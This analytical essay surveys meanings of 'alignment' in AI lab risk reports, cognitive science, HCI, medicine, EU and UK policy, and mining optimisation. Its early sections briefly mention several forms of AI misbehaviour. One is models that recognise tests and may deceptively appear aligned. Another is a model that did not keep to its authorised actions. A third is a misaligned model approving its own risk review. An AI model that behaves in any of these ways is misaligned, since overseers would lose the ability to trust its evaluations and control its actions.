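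Jha and colleagues answer several objections, including that people disagree only about values and that a single idea of alignment covers all three ideals. To the first, they reply convincingly that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so people who give low priority to preventing one must think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts. To the second, they reply that if a measure advances one ideal and sets back another, no single ideal can include both. This doesn't follow, because someone could treat the three ideals as parts of one goal and accept trade-offs between them. Doctors regard both the heart and the liver as part of a patient's health, even though a drug can help one and damage the other.

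A more modest objection is that the ideals seldom conflict in practice. The paper grants that outside evaluations of models could serve all three, but replies that the officials in charge may not know which evaluation they need. It also reports finding no published argument that the ideals are broadly compatible. Its advice, which holds up even if conflicts are rare, is that authors should state what they are aligning and with what, and use narrower terms, such as "preference alignment", when they study present systems as stand-ins for future ones.

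### Risk ratings and release decisions in 2026

By 2026, AI companies were using the word "misalignment" in documents that bear on whether they release a model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and another model it calls Model 2, assesses "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as a separate threat. It rates the expected harm as low for both known misalignment and undetected severe misalignment that depends on context. It calls undetected severe misalignment that is pervasive "very unlikely".

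Anthropic can list and count known failures, but it can only infer how likely unknown ones are. It supports "very unlikely" with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier models, deliberately adverse training experiments, the way it trained these models and its tests of their alignment. Each argument alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they can justify the stronger claim if they would fail for different reasons. For example, if two checks would each miss a misaligned model one time in five and their failures are unrelated, both would miss it one time in 25. But if both fail because the model recognises when someone is testing it, the second check adds nothing. The report lists this as one of its limitations, since models may notice tests more often than Anthropic believes.

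This use of "misalignment" resembles deceptive alignment in "Risks from Learned Optimization", where a system behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. It has little in common with InstructGPT's percentages, because such a system would also give good answers. Anthropic also had Claude review the risk assessment. This review may catch errors, but a misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve the assessment.

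In November 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.2 the same rating, "low", for misalignment risk. Zvi Mowshowitz, who regularly reviews system cards (the documents in which companies describe a new model and their tests of it), tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He thought that Anthropic's borderline risk decisions still depended on "vibes", because its staff collect a lot of data and then make a judgement. On biological risks, he asked what number would have changed the company's decision. The same question applies to misalignment, because a rating is hard to check without knowing what would have changed it.

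Anthropic sells the model under two names, and Fable 5.2 differs from Mythos 5.2 only in having stricter safeguards, mostly for biology and computer security. The two are equally aligned if alignment is a property of the model, but Fable is more aligned if alignment is a property of what the customer gets, as the word "harmless" suggests.

OpenAI has made alignment a condition for moving a model towards release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, says that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet the company's safety standards. Reuters had reported in September, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do. Since the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI has required stronger evidence of "aligned behavior" throughout training. This is again alignment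 in Leike's sense, which concerns what a system does.

OpenAI also writes that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. During training, it cuts models off from the internet and monitors them. It treats alignment as one protection among several, which is consistent with Christiano's 2018 observation that the term leaves out measures such as locking a system in a secure box. A model can also be dangerous in the wrong hands without being misaligned, and OpenAI's system cards assess some abilities separately. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, has a "preparedness assessment" for biological, cyber and self-improvement threats.

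The word also appears in product names. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists an announcement from 5 November that presents GPT-6 Cyber as an advance in "aligned cybersecurity agents". The title doesn't specify whether the agents are aligned with the customer's instructions or the public interest, a distinction that matters a great deal for software that can find weaknesses in computer systems.

OpenAI's fullest answer is its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the revised version has five core values. Three of them, being faithful to human intent, minimising harm and being honest, closely resemble Anthropic's three words from 2021. The models should follow the spirit of a request as well as its letter, and check with the user if he might not endorse the request on reflection. An assistant that did this would tell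 the man ordering pizza about the failed hygiene inspection. Users can override some of the principles, but OpenAI decides which, because only the Model Spec can set those at the top level.

The revision also changed the list of things that can go wrong, which used to have separate entries for "misaligned goals" and "execution errors". The new list combines them as failures that originate with GPT, alongside harmful instructions and manipulation by third parties. Mowshowitz would have kept them separate, perhaps because, as with the flight bookings, an assistant that lacks knowledge needs a different fix from one that has the wrong goal.

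## Other disciplines and governments, 2022 to 2026

By 2024, researchers in several other fields were using "alignment" for their own problems with AI. Some raised questions that AI researchers had mostly left out, such as whether people should adapt to the machine. Others mainly borrowed the name. Governments also adopted the word, the European Union in a law and the UK in a research fund.

### Whether a machine shares our concepts

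Cognitive scientists already had their own meaning of "alignment". In Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod's 2004 theory of conversation, two speakers align when they start to use language in the same way. If one keeps saying "sofa", the other tends to stop saying "couch". Both speakers adjust, and neither has to serve the other's aims.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, connected this older meaning with the one in AI. They argue that before people try to give machines human values, people and machines must "align the concepts they use to understand the world". In their example, a young child watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one. She thinks the tall glass holds more because she doesn't yet have the concept of volume. She and an adult may therefore disagree about who got more juice, even if both want equal shares.

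Machines make similar mistakes. One image classifier learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. Anyone who tested it only on photographs of wolves in snow would have wrongly concluded that it had learned the concept of a wolf. Rane and colleagues also cite a self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian. They say it crashed because it had no concept of people crossing the road away from a crosswalk.

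The wolf classifier resembles the maze agent that learned to seek red things instead of doors. But "Risks from Learned Optimization" defined inner alignment only for systems that search for ways to achieve an objective, and the classifier just labels photographs. Concept alignment therefore covers a failure that the earlier definition excluded, in which a system that pursues no goal uses a word differently from people.

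This failure is harder to notice in a language model because the model uses words fluently. Rane and colleagues borrow an argument from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a stranger say "gavagai" and point towards a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit, an attached part of a rabbit, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing doesn't show which. Similarly, a model that uses the word "harm" correctly in a thousand conversations might still not mean what people mean by it. Training on raters' rankings may not help, because it adjusts behaviour and nobody knows exactly how it changes a model's concepts.

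Rane and colleagues propose judging machines by what people can reasonably expect of one another. If psychologists found that children usually recognise an apple by sight at 18 months, know how it feels and tastes by three years, and use the word reliably by five, researchers could test a machine for each of these abilities. A machine would fail if it made mistakes that people would not. The standard is meant for machines that work among people. Rane and colleagues accept that strange behaviour can be welcome elsewhere, as when the program AlphaGo beat a Go champion with a move that he said no human would have made.

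Their claim that concepts must come first is too strong. An adult can pour the juice into two identical glasses without waiting for the child to understand volume. Shared concepts are also not enough, since the flight assistant that earned a commission had the correct concept of Gatwick.

AI researchers had also described versions of this problem before. MIRI had described a machine that mistook happy-looking figures for happy people, and Shapiro and Shachter had written about a user and a machine with no terms in common. Cognitive scientists can contribute ways to measure how well two people coordinate. One measure, which compares patterns in two speakers' behaviour over time, rose in friendly conversations and fell in arguments. Rane and colleagues think it might also work between people and machines. It would need to be combined with another check, because a flattering chatbot could have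 a friendly conversation about apples without sharing our concept of an apple.

### Whether people should adapt

Researchers in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, asked whether people should adapt to AI as well as AI to people. In *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024) reviewed 411 papers, selected from 34,213 published between January 2019 and January 2024 and classified by thirteen researchers. They concluded that most alignment research treated alignment as fixed and one-way, with only the machine adjusting, and proposed adding a second direction, "Aligning Humans to AI".

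Shen and colleagues want research on how people's thinking and behaviour change around AI, to help people with "understanding, critiquing, collaborating with, and adapting to" it. They do not mean that people should be taught to obey machines. They cite a study in which people who wrote with an AI assistant came to write differently and to see writing differently. A system that matched its users' wishes at first may therefore not match them a year later, partly because of its own influence on them.

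For the first direction, the machine's side, they chose values, the last of Gabriel's six targets, as what AI should be aligned with. They argue that AI should match the varied values of everyone it affects, including people who never use it. They listed 69 values, starting from a psychological theory of basic human values and adding others from the papers, such as usability. According to their list, none of the 411 papers examined loyalty or protecting the environment. They favour combining people's views fairly but leave open which voting rule to use. They looked only at what models produce, not at their inner workings, so the review cannot address Christiano's question of what a system is trying to do.

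It is less clear what would count as failure in the second direction. Suppose 70 out of 100 travellers get the London airport they want from a flight assistant, and a year later 95 do. There are several possible explanations:

- The company has taught the assistant to ask which airport they prefer.
- The travellers have learned to name the airport in their request.
- Some travellers have got tired of correcting the assistant and now accept whichever airport it picks.

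The assistant has improved only in the first case. The second is a sensible adaptation, like learning to use a search engine. In the third, the travellers have lowered their expectations, a danger Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had warned about. The figure would be 95 in all three cases. The definition by Shen and colleagues gives some protection because it includes criticism as well as adaptation, and they want people to be able to spot and stop risky behaviour once a system is in use. But the definition still lacks a way to distinguish good adaptation from giving up.

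In design, *Positive AI* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2024) follows Christian's book in defining alignment as research on systems that are "aligned with human values and intent". It explains alignment through the principal-agent problem, using the example of a mechanic who recommends unnecessary repairs. The paper focuses on wellbeing, which is closest to Gabriel's "interests".

They also say that much more has to be aligned. At a video service such as Netflix, this includes the recommendation algorithm, the autoplay feature, the figures managers use when buying programmes, and even who gets a chance to enter the film industry. A designer who can change only the algorithm can affect which film a viewer sees next, while one who can switch off autoplay can affect whether the viewer watches another film at all.

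van der Maden and colleagues then suggest that in many cases institutions should adapt to AI instead. ChatGPT's makers could try to stop pupils from using it to cheat, or teachers could redesign their courses around it. Most of the definitions in AI research have no place for the second option, because it leaves the system exactly as it was. It is a useful addition, but it makes the question of who decides more pressing. The company that sells the chatbot would probably prefer the schools to do the adapting, since that costs it nothing.

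Designers who aim at wellbeing also have trouble telling whether they have succeeded. Nobody can observe wellbeing directly, so they need a proxy. Wellbeing also changes slowly, while companies change their software quickly. Suppose a video service adjusts its recommendations every two weeks and surveys its viewers' wellbeing once a year. If the result is worse than last year's, any of the 26 adjustments could be responsible, as could something unrelated to the service.

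Parts of wellbeing can also conflict. Van der Maden and colleagues mention autonomy and social connection on the discussion site Reddit. They cite the writer Sam Harris, who regards values such as fairness as contributors to wellbeing, not as separate ends. The trade-off between objectives remains under his view, because someone still has to decide how much each part counts.

### An aircraft with nothing to learn

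*Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (Tallam, 2025) takes the perspective of systems engineering, the discipline of making complex systems work as a whole. It defines alignment even more broadly, as "the fidelity of an entity's behavior to an intended goal". The entity doesn't have to be intelligent, so a lift that stops at the wrong floor is misaligned by this definition.

One of Tallam's main examples is MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier models, which affected its handling, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. MCAS pushed the nose down if a single sensor, which measured the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air, gave too high a reading. A faulty sensor could make it do this repeatedly when the angle was normal. Two aircraft crashed, killing people on board.

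Tallam calls this an alignment failure and describes the software's behaviour as "goal misgeneralization", a term for a system that learns a goal in training and misapplies it elsewhere. But MCAS had not learned anything, and Tallam also describes it as a "static rule-based system". It applied its rule correctly to a false reading. Like the flight assistant that had no information about the traveller's sister, it needed better information. A second sensor might have helped, but MCAS had no objective function to improve.

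According to Tallam, Boeing had not trained the pilots properly on MCAS, the software did not allow for normal reaction times, and overriding it by hand took excessive force. Tallam reports a similar problem with Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that some drivers treated as fully autonomous. In several fatal crashes, drivers tried to take over too late. At 108 km/h, a car travels 60 metres in the two seconds a driver might need to notice a mistake and react.

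Wiener worried in 1960 about machines too fast for anyone to interrupt, and MIRI studied whether a machine would let someone press its shutdown button. Tallam's cases show a further problem, that a person may have a working control but be unable to use it in time. This is useful to know, but engineers can say it without the word "alignment", which makes it harder to see that the fault lay in a sensor and a cockpit.

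### Whose values count in medicine

Doctors use "alignment" in a sense closer to Gabriel's, and they have dealt for decades with the question of whose values to follow. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2024) defines alignment as the degree to which an AI system's "behaviors and actions are congruent with human values", where values include principles, standards and preferences.

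Yu and colleagues' main example is a 14-year-old boy who is shorter than about 90% of boys his age and has no known condition that would explain his height. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a test, which is below what doctors in the US consider normal (above 10) but normal in many other countries (above 7). The decision is whether he should have daily hormone injections for two years, which may add little or nothing to his adult height. Yu and colleagues gave his case to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and told it to take the view of his doctor, an insurance company and his parents in turn. They use the example to show how easily a model's instructions can change the values behind its advice.

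Experts disagree partly about what counts as a low hormone level, but Yu and colleagues think at least as much of the controversy comes from how people weigh the risks and benefits. They recommend drawing on medical decision analysis, which separates the probability of each outcome from its utility, or how much it matters to someone.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone agrees the boy has a 30% chance of gaining 2 cm. He values the extra height at 10 points and counts the injections as a loss of 2, so treatment is worth 1 point to him on average. His doctor agrees about the injections but values the height at only 5 points. For her, treatment is worth −0.5 points, so she advises against it. Better research would end their disagreement only if it showed that the chance was below 20%, in which case neither would want treatment, or above 40%, in which case both would.

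This separation helps clarify what would show failure. If a system recommends the wrong treatment, it may have misjudged the probabilities, or it may have used someone else's utilities. The first mistake calls for better medical data and the second for a conversation with the patient. A language model can recommend a treatment without stating its probabilities or utilities, so it may be impossible to tell which mistake it made.

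Doctors also have ways to find out a patient's utilities. In the standard gamble, a patient chooses between living with her illness for certain and a treatment that will either restore her health or kill her. If she can't decide when the treatment has a 90% chance of success, her utility for living with the illness is 0.9, on a scale where death is 0 and full health is 1. In the time trade-off, she says how many years of life she would give up to be healthy. Someone who would trade ten years of illness for eight years of health gives the illness a utility of 0.8.

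Such questions take time, and the answers depend on how the doctor words them. Researchers therefore often survey a sample of the population and use the average answer, which may not suit a particular patient. These methods are at least attempts to ask the people who will live with the result. Yu and colleagues point out that language models instead get some of their values from hired raters.

They also show that value judgements were part of medical software long before language models. Doctors estimate kidney function with a short equation. Until 2021 it included an adjustment for whether the patient was Black, which was meant to make the estimate more accurate. In 2020 major hospitals began to challenge the adjustment, partly because it could delay Black patients' access to transplants. A national task force then recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy and fairness.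 Yu and colleagues say that such an equation could hardly count as AI. Unlike Tallam, they discuss it as a question of values without calling it misaligned.

They conclude that medical AI should reflect the values and goals of patients. This answer is easier to reach in medicine than in AI research, because doctors already have a duty to put patients first. It doesn't settle every case, though. The boy wants the injections, but his parents also have a say, and an insurer may refuse to pay.

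Later medical work has proposed telling people which values a system favours. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* reports on a paper that suggests labelling clinical AI tools to show, for example, whether they give priority to saving money or to aggressive treatment. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, pointed out that nobody had the data to fill in such labels, and set out to measure how clinical language models respond when patients state their values. With a label, a hospital could see what a system is aligned with and judge whether that is acceptable. But a label for a model like GPT-4 could soon be out of date, since a single instruction can make the model argue for the insurer.

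Susan M. Wolf, a legal scholar and co-author of the labelling paper, has argued that evaluators should instead check whether clinical AI is aligned with patients' established rights. She made the argument at a journal's online event, according to the University of Minnesota's *Use of AI in Healthcare Decisions Could Violate Patient Rights*. Her proposal gives unusually definite answers to the four questions. The system has to match the law, legislatures and courts decide what the law requires, and a violation shows that the system has failed. This is a minimum standard, however, because a tool can respect all of a patient's rights and still give her poor advice.

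The event's title paired "value alignment" with "incentive divergence". Healthcare Innovation's *Why Value Alignment Is Becoming Healthcare AI's Defining Issue* says the event centred on what clinical systems are optimised to do and who benefits. Insurers, hospitals and software companies can disagree about this however well the software works, so part of the problem is one economists have long studied, between people with different incentives.

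Medical researchers also use "alignment" for a kind of training, whatever its result. In the subtitle of *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2026) contrast "algorithmic improvement" with the quality of clinical decisions. The paradox seems to depend on this meaning. If "aligned" meant that a model served patients well, an aligned model that made poor decisions would be a contradiction.

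### The European Union and human intent

*Recital 110* of the EU's AI Act lists "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" among the risks from general-purpose AI models that, according to the recital, international approaches have identified. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that explain a law's purpose but don't impose duties themselves.

This use is narrow, since the recital lists intentional misuse, discrimination, disinformation, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves as separate items. Christian's book had treated biased sentencing tools and uncontrollable machines as examples of one alignment problem, but the recital puts bias under a different heading. The recital also avoids a question that Ji and colleagues could not settle in their survey, which was whether a system that helps a terrorist is aligned. Under the recital, that is misuse, whether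 or not the system does what its user intends.

The recital doesn't specify whose intent matters. Suppose a developer builds a chatbot to be honest, and a shop that uses it tells it to hide the fact that a cheaper product is available. If a customer then asks for the cheapest product, the chatbot cannot do what the developer, the shop and the customer all intend, and "human intent" could equally mean the intent of any of the three.

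The EU's code of practice for these models uses a similar phrase. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, reports that the code lists "misalignment with human intent" among a model's propensities, or tendencies. The code lists unreliable performance and discriminatory bias as separate propensities, and the ability to evade human oversight as a capability. This is close to Christiano's distinction between what a system is trying to do and how well it can do it. Because the code lists misalignment and unreliability separately, a company can't show that a model is aligned just by showing that it is reliable.

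### The UK's Alignment Project

The UK used the word "alignment" to decide which research to fund. Its AI Security Institute (AISI) launched a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025, and the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists Anthropic and Amazon Web Services among the partners and says the fund also offers £5 million of computing credits.

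Those involved have described its purpose in several ways:

- AISI wants powerful systems to "reliably act as we intend them to", without unintended or harmful behaviour.
- Peter Kyle, then the minister responsible for technology, spoke of technology "behaving in our interests".
- Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, warned that misaligned systems could act in ways "beyond our ability to control".
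- A UK government press release said that solving alignment would remove a barrier to the adoption of AI, namely a lack of trust, and help to keep Britain competitive.

Gabriel lists intentions and interests as separate targets, and they can conflict. A system that followed the man's intentions would give him the salty pizza he ordered against his doctor's advice, but one that served his interests might not. Irving's concern is closest to takeover avoidance, the third ideal that Jha and colleagues described. The word "we" is also vague, since it could mean the developers, the British public or everyone.

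AISI invites researchers from fields as different as cognitive science and information theory, and a broad description lets a psychologist who studies shared concepts and a mathematician who studies learning algorithms apply to the same fund. Reviewers need a more precise description to choose between proposals, because a project that makes chatbots follow instructions better may do little to prevent a loss of control.

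Trust is the least suitable of the four as a sign of success. It depends on what people believe about a system, and they can overestimate or underestimate it. The drivers who relied too heavily on Tesla's Autopilot trusted it, which is partly why they were slow to take the wheel.

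## Mining, 2023 to 2026

The phrase reached mining research through Christian's book. Chandramohan and Pyle, of the engineering firm Ausenco, wrote *Can A.I. Save the Mining Industry?* for the 2024 International Mineral Processing Congress in Washington. The paper credits Christian with coining the phrase, although Russell had published "the value alignment problem" six years before the book came out. Its reference list includes Russell's 2021 BBC lectures.

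### Cost per tonne and emissions

Mining companies have traditionally tried to lower the cost of each tonne they produce, which they can measure clearly using their accounts and instruments. Many now also want to cut their greenhouse gas emissions, which can require different decisions. Chandramohan and Pyle ask how a system that uses AI will "know which path to take", and they call this the alignment problem. They illustrate the choice with a diagram from 2023. That year, Chandramohan and a colleague gave a talk on the value of AI at the World Mining Congress in Brisbane.

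Emissions are harder to measure than costs. Companies usually sort them into three scopes: the fuel a company burns itself (scope 1), the electricity it buys (scope 2) and the rest of its supply chain, including its contractors' lorries (scope 3). Chandramohan and Pyle warn that the figures can be merely qualitative, depending on the scope and the data source.

They also argue that "value" means different things to different people around a mine, and they set this out in a table. In shortened form, it reads:

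| | Operating mine | Developing mine | Environment and community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Process more ore and recover more of its metal | Find richer ore, and find harmful elements in it | Use less energy and water where they are scarce, disturb less land, and involve local people |
| Measure | Throughput and metal recovery | Cost per tonne and net present value (what future profits are worth today) | Lower emissions, permits, a share of the profits |
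| Data | Precise readings from sensors in real time | Estimates from drill samples | Surveys and local laws, with accuracy that depends heavily on outside factors |
| Whose value | The mine's operator | The company's shareholders | The environment, the community and regional laws |

The last row is the best part of the paper. Many AI researchers write about alignment with "human values" without saying whose, but Chandramohan and Pyle name three sets of interests and show how well a company can measure each. The table also shows that interests within a mine can conflict, even leaving aside those of its neighbours. An operator whose bonus depends on throughput may want to process soft ore because it grinds quickly, even if the shareholders would earn more from harder, richer ore.

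The data get less precise from left to right across the table. This is a warning sign because a system can most easily neglect what its designers find hardest to measure, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender example.

Chandramohan and Pyle then ask companies to distinguish objectives, which they consider definite, from preferences, which they consider more subjective. They warn that giving weight to the wrong one could be catastrophic for the business and the environment. A company does need to tell its software clearly what to pursue. But they also describe value to the community as subjective, so a reader could conclude that throughput is an objective and clean water only a preference. Being able to measure throughput precisely doesn't make it more important than clean water.

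Their distinction is also hard to apply to the conflict they started with. A company can try to measure both cost and emissions, but the software can't choose a plan unless the company also judges how much extra cost it should accept to avoid a tonne of emissions.

### Three plans for one mine

Suppose a mining company uses software to choose between plans for digging and processing its ore. The software counts each tonne of carbon dioxide a plan would emit as a cost of $200, adds this to the plan's operating cost, and picks the plan with the lowest total.

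Plan A costs $20 per tonne of ore and emits 30 kg of carbon dioxide. Plan B costs $22 and emits 18 kg. At a carbon price of $200 per tonne, the totals are $26.00 and $25.60, so the software picks B. At $150, they are $24.50 and $24.70, so it picks A. The choice changes at about $167 because B costs $2 more and saves 12 kg.

The software worked correctly in both cases. Both involve a trade-off between objectives, like the courier firm's deduction for speed, and a manager who dislikes the result can change the carbon price.

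In plan C, a contractor hauls the ore with old diesel lorries at a cost of $20.50. Nobody measures the contractor's fuel, so the plan's reported emissions are 10 kg when its actual emissions are 35 kg.

| Plan | Operating cost | Reported emissions | Actual emissions | Software's score | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $20.00 | 30 kg | 30 kg | $26.00 | $26.00 |
| B | $22.00 | 18 kg | 18 kg | $25.60 | $25.60 |
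| C | $20.50 | 10 kg | 35 kg | $22.50 | $27.50 |

The software picks C, the worst of the three. This is misalignment, because the company wanted the lowest true total but gave the software a proxy that left out the lorries. A is the best choice on cost alone, and B is the best on emissions alone. Nobody who knew the facts would choose C, since A is both cheaper and cleaner than C.

With no carbon price, the software would pick A. At any price above $25, it would switch to C, because C's apparent saving of 20 kg would outweigh its extra 50 cents. A company that introduced such a price to reduce its emissions would instead raise them from 30 kg to 35 kg per tonne of ore. Banning plans that emit more than 20 kg would not help either, because the software would reject A but accept C on its reported figure, and C costs less than B.

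Misalignment doesn't always lead to a bad choice. If the lorries were newer and plan C emitted 25 kg, its true total would be $25.50 and it would be the best plan by 10 cents. The software would have picked the best plan by luck, which is why Großmann warned against judging alignment by outcomes alone.

### Which problem the paper describes

In their question about plans A and B, Chandramohan and Pyle seem to assume that there is a correct path for the system to find. But if the company has not decided how much it cares about emissions, the software has no preference to match, and better AI will not supply one.

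A more generous reading is that the company has made its decision and needs to get it into the software. This is an alignment problem in the original sense. Say the board values emissions at $200 but an engineer enters $20 by mistake. The software scores A at $20.60 and B at $22.36, and picks A. Another company might value emissions at $20 and get the same plan for a good reason. An investigator who saw only the choice could not tell the two companies apart.

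Chandramohan and Pyle come closer to plan C in their conclusion, where they answer "no" to the question in their title and argue that AI can't make correct predictions for a mine without working instruments and good data. They mean mainly ore and machinery, but the advice also applies to the lorries. A fuel meter would raise plan C's score to $27.50, so the software would switch to B. Their advice on instruments is therefore more useful for preventing misalignment than the passage where they use the phrase.

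Some AI researchers have also listed trade-offs under alignment. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), a research agenda, includes "tradeoffs of complex goals" among the challenges of aligning objectives, alongside proxy gaming, in which a system exploits the flaws in a proxy. This gives Chandramohan and Pyle some support. But getting a system to balance several goals can be technically hard even after people have chosen the balance, and only this technical difficulty, not the choice itself, is a matter of getting the system to do what they want.

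*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) offers better support by distinguishing "direct" from "social" alignment. A system is directly aligned if it achieves its operator's goals. Social alignment also takes account of the system's effects on other people, including costs that the operator doesn't pay. If a company ignores emissions, its software will choose plan A at $20 per tonne of ore, and the software is directly aligned with the company. But if each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage to other people, the full cost is $26.00 for plan A and $25.60 for plan B, so choosing plan A leaves everyone together 40 cents worse off per tonne of ore.

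In this sense the conflict between cost and emissions can be an alignment problem, and the remedy is political. Korinek and Balwit recommend better implementation for problems of direct alignment, but for problems of social alignment they want governments to enforce existing norms and create new ones. A tax of $200 a tonne on emissions would make the company's calculation match society's. If the tax relied on the company's own reports, the software would still choose plan C. If the government taxed the carbon in fuel instead, the contractor would pay for its missing 25 kg and could add $5 to its bill. Plan C would then score $27.50, and nobody would need to fit a meter.

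However, a tax can't settle every conflict. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" adds that even if companies paid for all the harm they cause others, the economy would still not be fully aligned with human values. A family whose burial ground lies over the ore may refuse to sell at any price.

An accountant working by hand would choose the same plans as the software, so the connection to AI is open to question. By the standard of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a single bad choice of plan C would probably not count as an AI alignment problem. But if the software kept proposing plans and learned that its score improved whenever it gave the contractor more work, it might move all the haulage to the dirtiest lorries. That would be "strategic" misalignment in their sense.

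Plan C also fits two of LaCroix's three axes, objectives and information. He argues that problems on the two often make each other worse. But his information axis concerns gaps between people and AI systems. Here the contractor has information that both the company and its software lack, so better access to the software's reasoning would not reveal it.

### Putting production first

Chandramohan and Pyle advise companies to list the constraints a system must work within, such as energy, water, operating costs and environmental measures, and then rank them. They suggest beginning with production and expect the system to learn to change the order over time.

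This makes engineering sense. One of their examples is a SAG mill, a large rotating drum that breaks up ore. They estimate that a basic controller adds about 5% to the mill's value and a more advanced one 6 to 15%, while an AI-driven controller, which needs the advanced one underneath it, adds 2 to 5%. A company should therefore get its plant running steadily before it adds AI.

It is less clear how the system would learn a new order of priorities. Sensors will detect harder ore or a water shortage, and the system can adjust. But no sensor measures how much a tonne of carbon dioxide matters, so someone has to set a price or a limit before the system has a basis for giving emissions higher priority. If production strictly came first, the software would never choose plan B, however high the carbon price.

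The AI-driven mill controller has the same gap. Its objective is to reduce operating costs or increase efficiency. It also receives environmental data, such as emissions figures, but may give them no weight.

Starting with production could also make a later change more expensive. If a company spends five years buying lorries and signing contracts to suit the cheapest plan, plan B may no longer cost only $2 more. The order in which engineers build a system can become the company's order of priorities, even if nobody intended it.

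The paper's final recommendations include using experts to define the value of the business, in cost per tonne or in emissions. An expert can calculate how much carbon dioxide a litre of diesel produces, but has no special authority to decide how much dust a village should put up with in return for jobs. The recommendation gives the community no part in the decision, although the community had its own column in the table.

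### Other names for the same conflict

This is the only known paper in mining research that uses "the alignment problem" in this way, and no counterpart is known in oil and gas. One paper by two engineers at one firm is not enough to show that the industry has adopted the phrase.

Even these engineers did not make the alignment problem a theme of their other work that year. *In DATA, We Trust*, by Chandramohan, Pyle and Lane, is about the quality of the data behind AI in mining. Drill samples give only a statistical picture of the ore, and harsh conditions in a plant can make instruments drift. Neither their abstract nor the one in the published proceedings mentions alignment. The published version, *In data, we trust* (2024), credits Alan Turing with coining the term "artificial intelligence" in the late 1950s. Turing died in 1954, and the term comes from a 1955 proposal by John McCarthy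 and others. The mistake about Christian was therefore probably careless history rather than a considered claim about where the alignment problem began.

The industry usually calls such conflicts "optimisation". *AI & digital twins for mining explained*, a trade article, divides the uses of AI in 2023 into prediction, which covers exploration and safety, and optimisation, which covers haulage, processing and ESG (environmental, social and governance matters). Engineers can say what a good lorry schedule would achieve, but people living by a river may disagree with the mine about what optimisation should achieve there. Using the same word for both makes protecting the river sound much like scheduling lorries.

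The mining company MMG and the engineering firm Hatch built an AI controller, now in use, for flotation, a process in which bubbles lift particles of valuable mineral out of a mixture of ground rock and water. According to Hatch's *AI breakthrough in mineral processing unlocking millions in value*, they commissioned it in January 2025, and it continually adjusts the process to maximise "net smelter return", which is roughly what a mine earns for its product after paying for transport and smelting. The controller therefore has a definite target to be aligned with, which is revenue. As usually defined, net smelter return leaves out the mine's own costs, so the engineers would have to limit the use of chemicals and electricity in some other way. Emissions would also need their own term or limit.

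Corrigan and Laye, who worked at the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich, examined the conflict between profit and the environment in *The Use of AI in the Mining Industry* (2022), two years before Chandramohan and Pyle. They described the task as multi-objective optimisation, which means looking for plans that do well on several goals at once. With accurate data, a manager can use this method to rule out plan C, because plan A is better for both profit and the environment, and then choose between plans A and B herself.

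Corrigan and Laye say this choice remains. Whoever designs the system has to decide how much weight to give profit, the environment, culture and the community. They ask whether cultural uses of land should come before community development, who is accountable for the answer, and how that person could justify it. Chandramohan and Pyle had asked how the system will know which path to take. Corrigan and Laye's questions are better because they identify a decision that a person has to make and defend.

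Corrigan and Laye also say that data on the environment, culture and local government may be scarcer or less accurate in some regions, including parts of the Global South where companies mine cobalt and copper. Even a system that weighted these factors heavily could neglect them if its data were poor, as happened with the lorries in plan C. They want workers, local officials and nearby communities to take part, partly because these people may know what the data leave out.

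They are also concerned that efficient mining can lead to more mining. They report that driverless lorries had cut operating costs by 15%, and they warn that the same tools could make coal and other fossil fuels cheaper to extract. If a mine that digs 10 million tonnes of ore a year switched from plan A to plan B, its emissions would fall from 300,000 tonnes to 180,000. If better software also made it profitable to dig 20 million tonnes, emissions would rise to 360,000. A system scored on emissions per tonne of ore would appear to have succeeded, because that figure would be 40% lower than under plan A, even though total emissions would be 20% higher.

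IEAI's project page, *The Potential for AI in the Extractive Industries to Promote Multi-objective Optimization*, says that the economic uses of AI have grown, while people have overlooked its use for several sustainability goals at once. MMG's revenue target fits that description, though it is only one example.

*Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, likewise describes the conflict without the phrase "the alignment problem". It uses the term "competing objectives" and gives the oil industry as a clear example, because companies there use AI to find and extract oil faster. It also describes a supply-chain system that minimises cost and so chooses ships that emit more carbon than rail freight would. Both systems may be doing exactly what their owners want. The term "competing objectives" makes it easier to see that the dispute is between people and that fixing the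 software would not end it.

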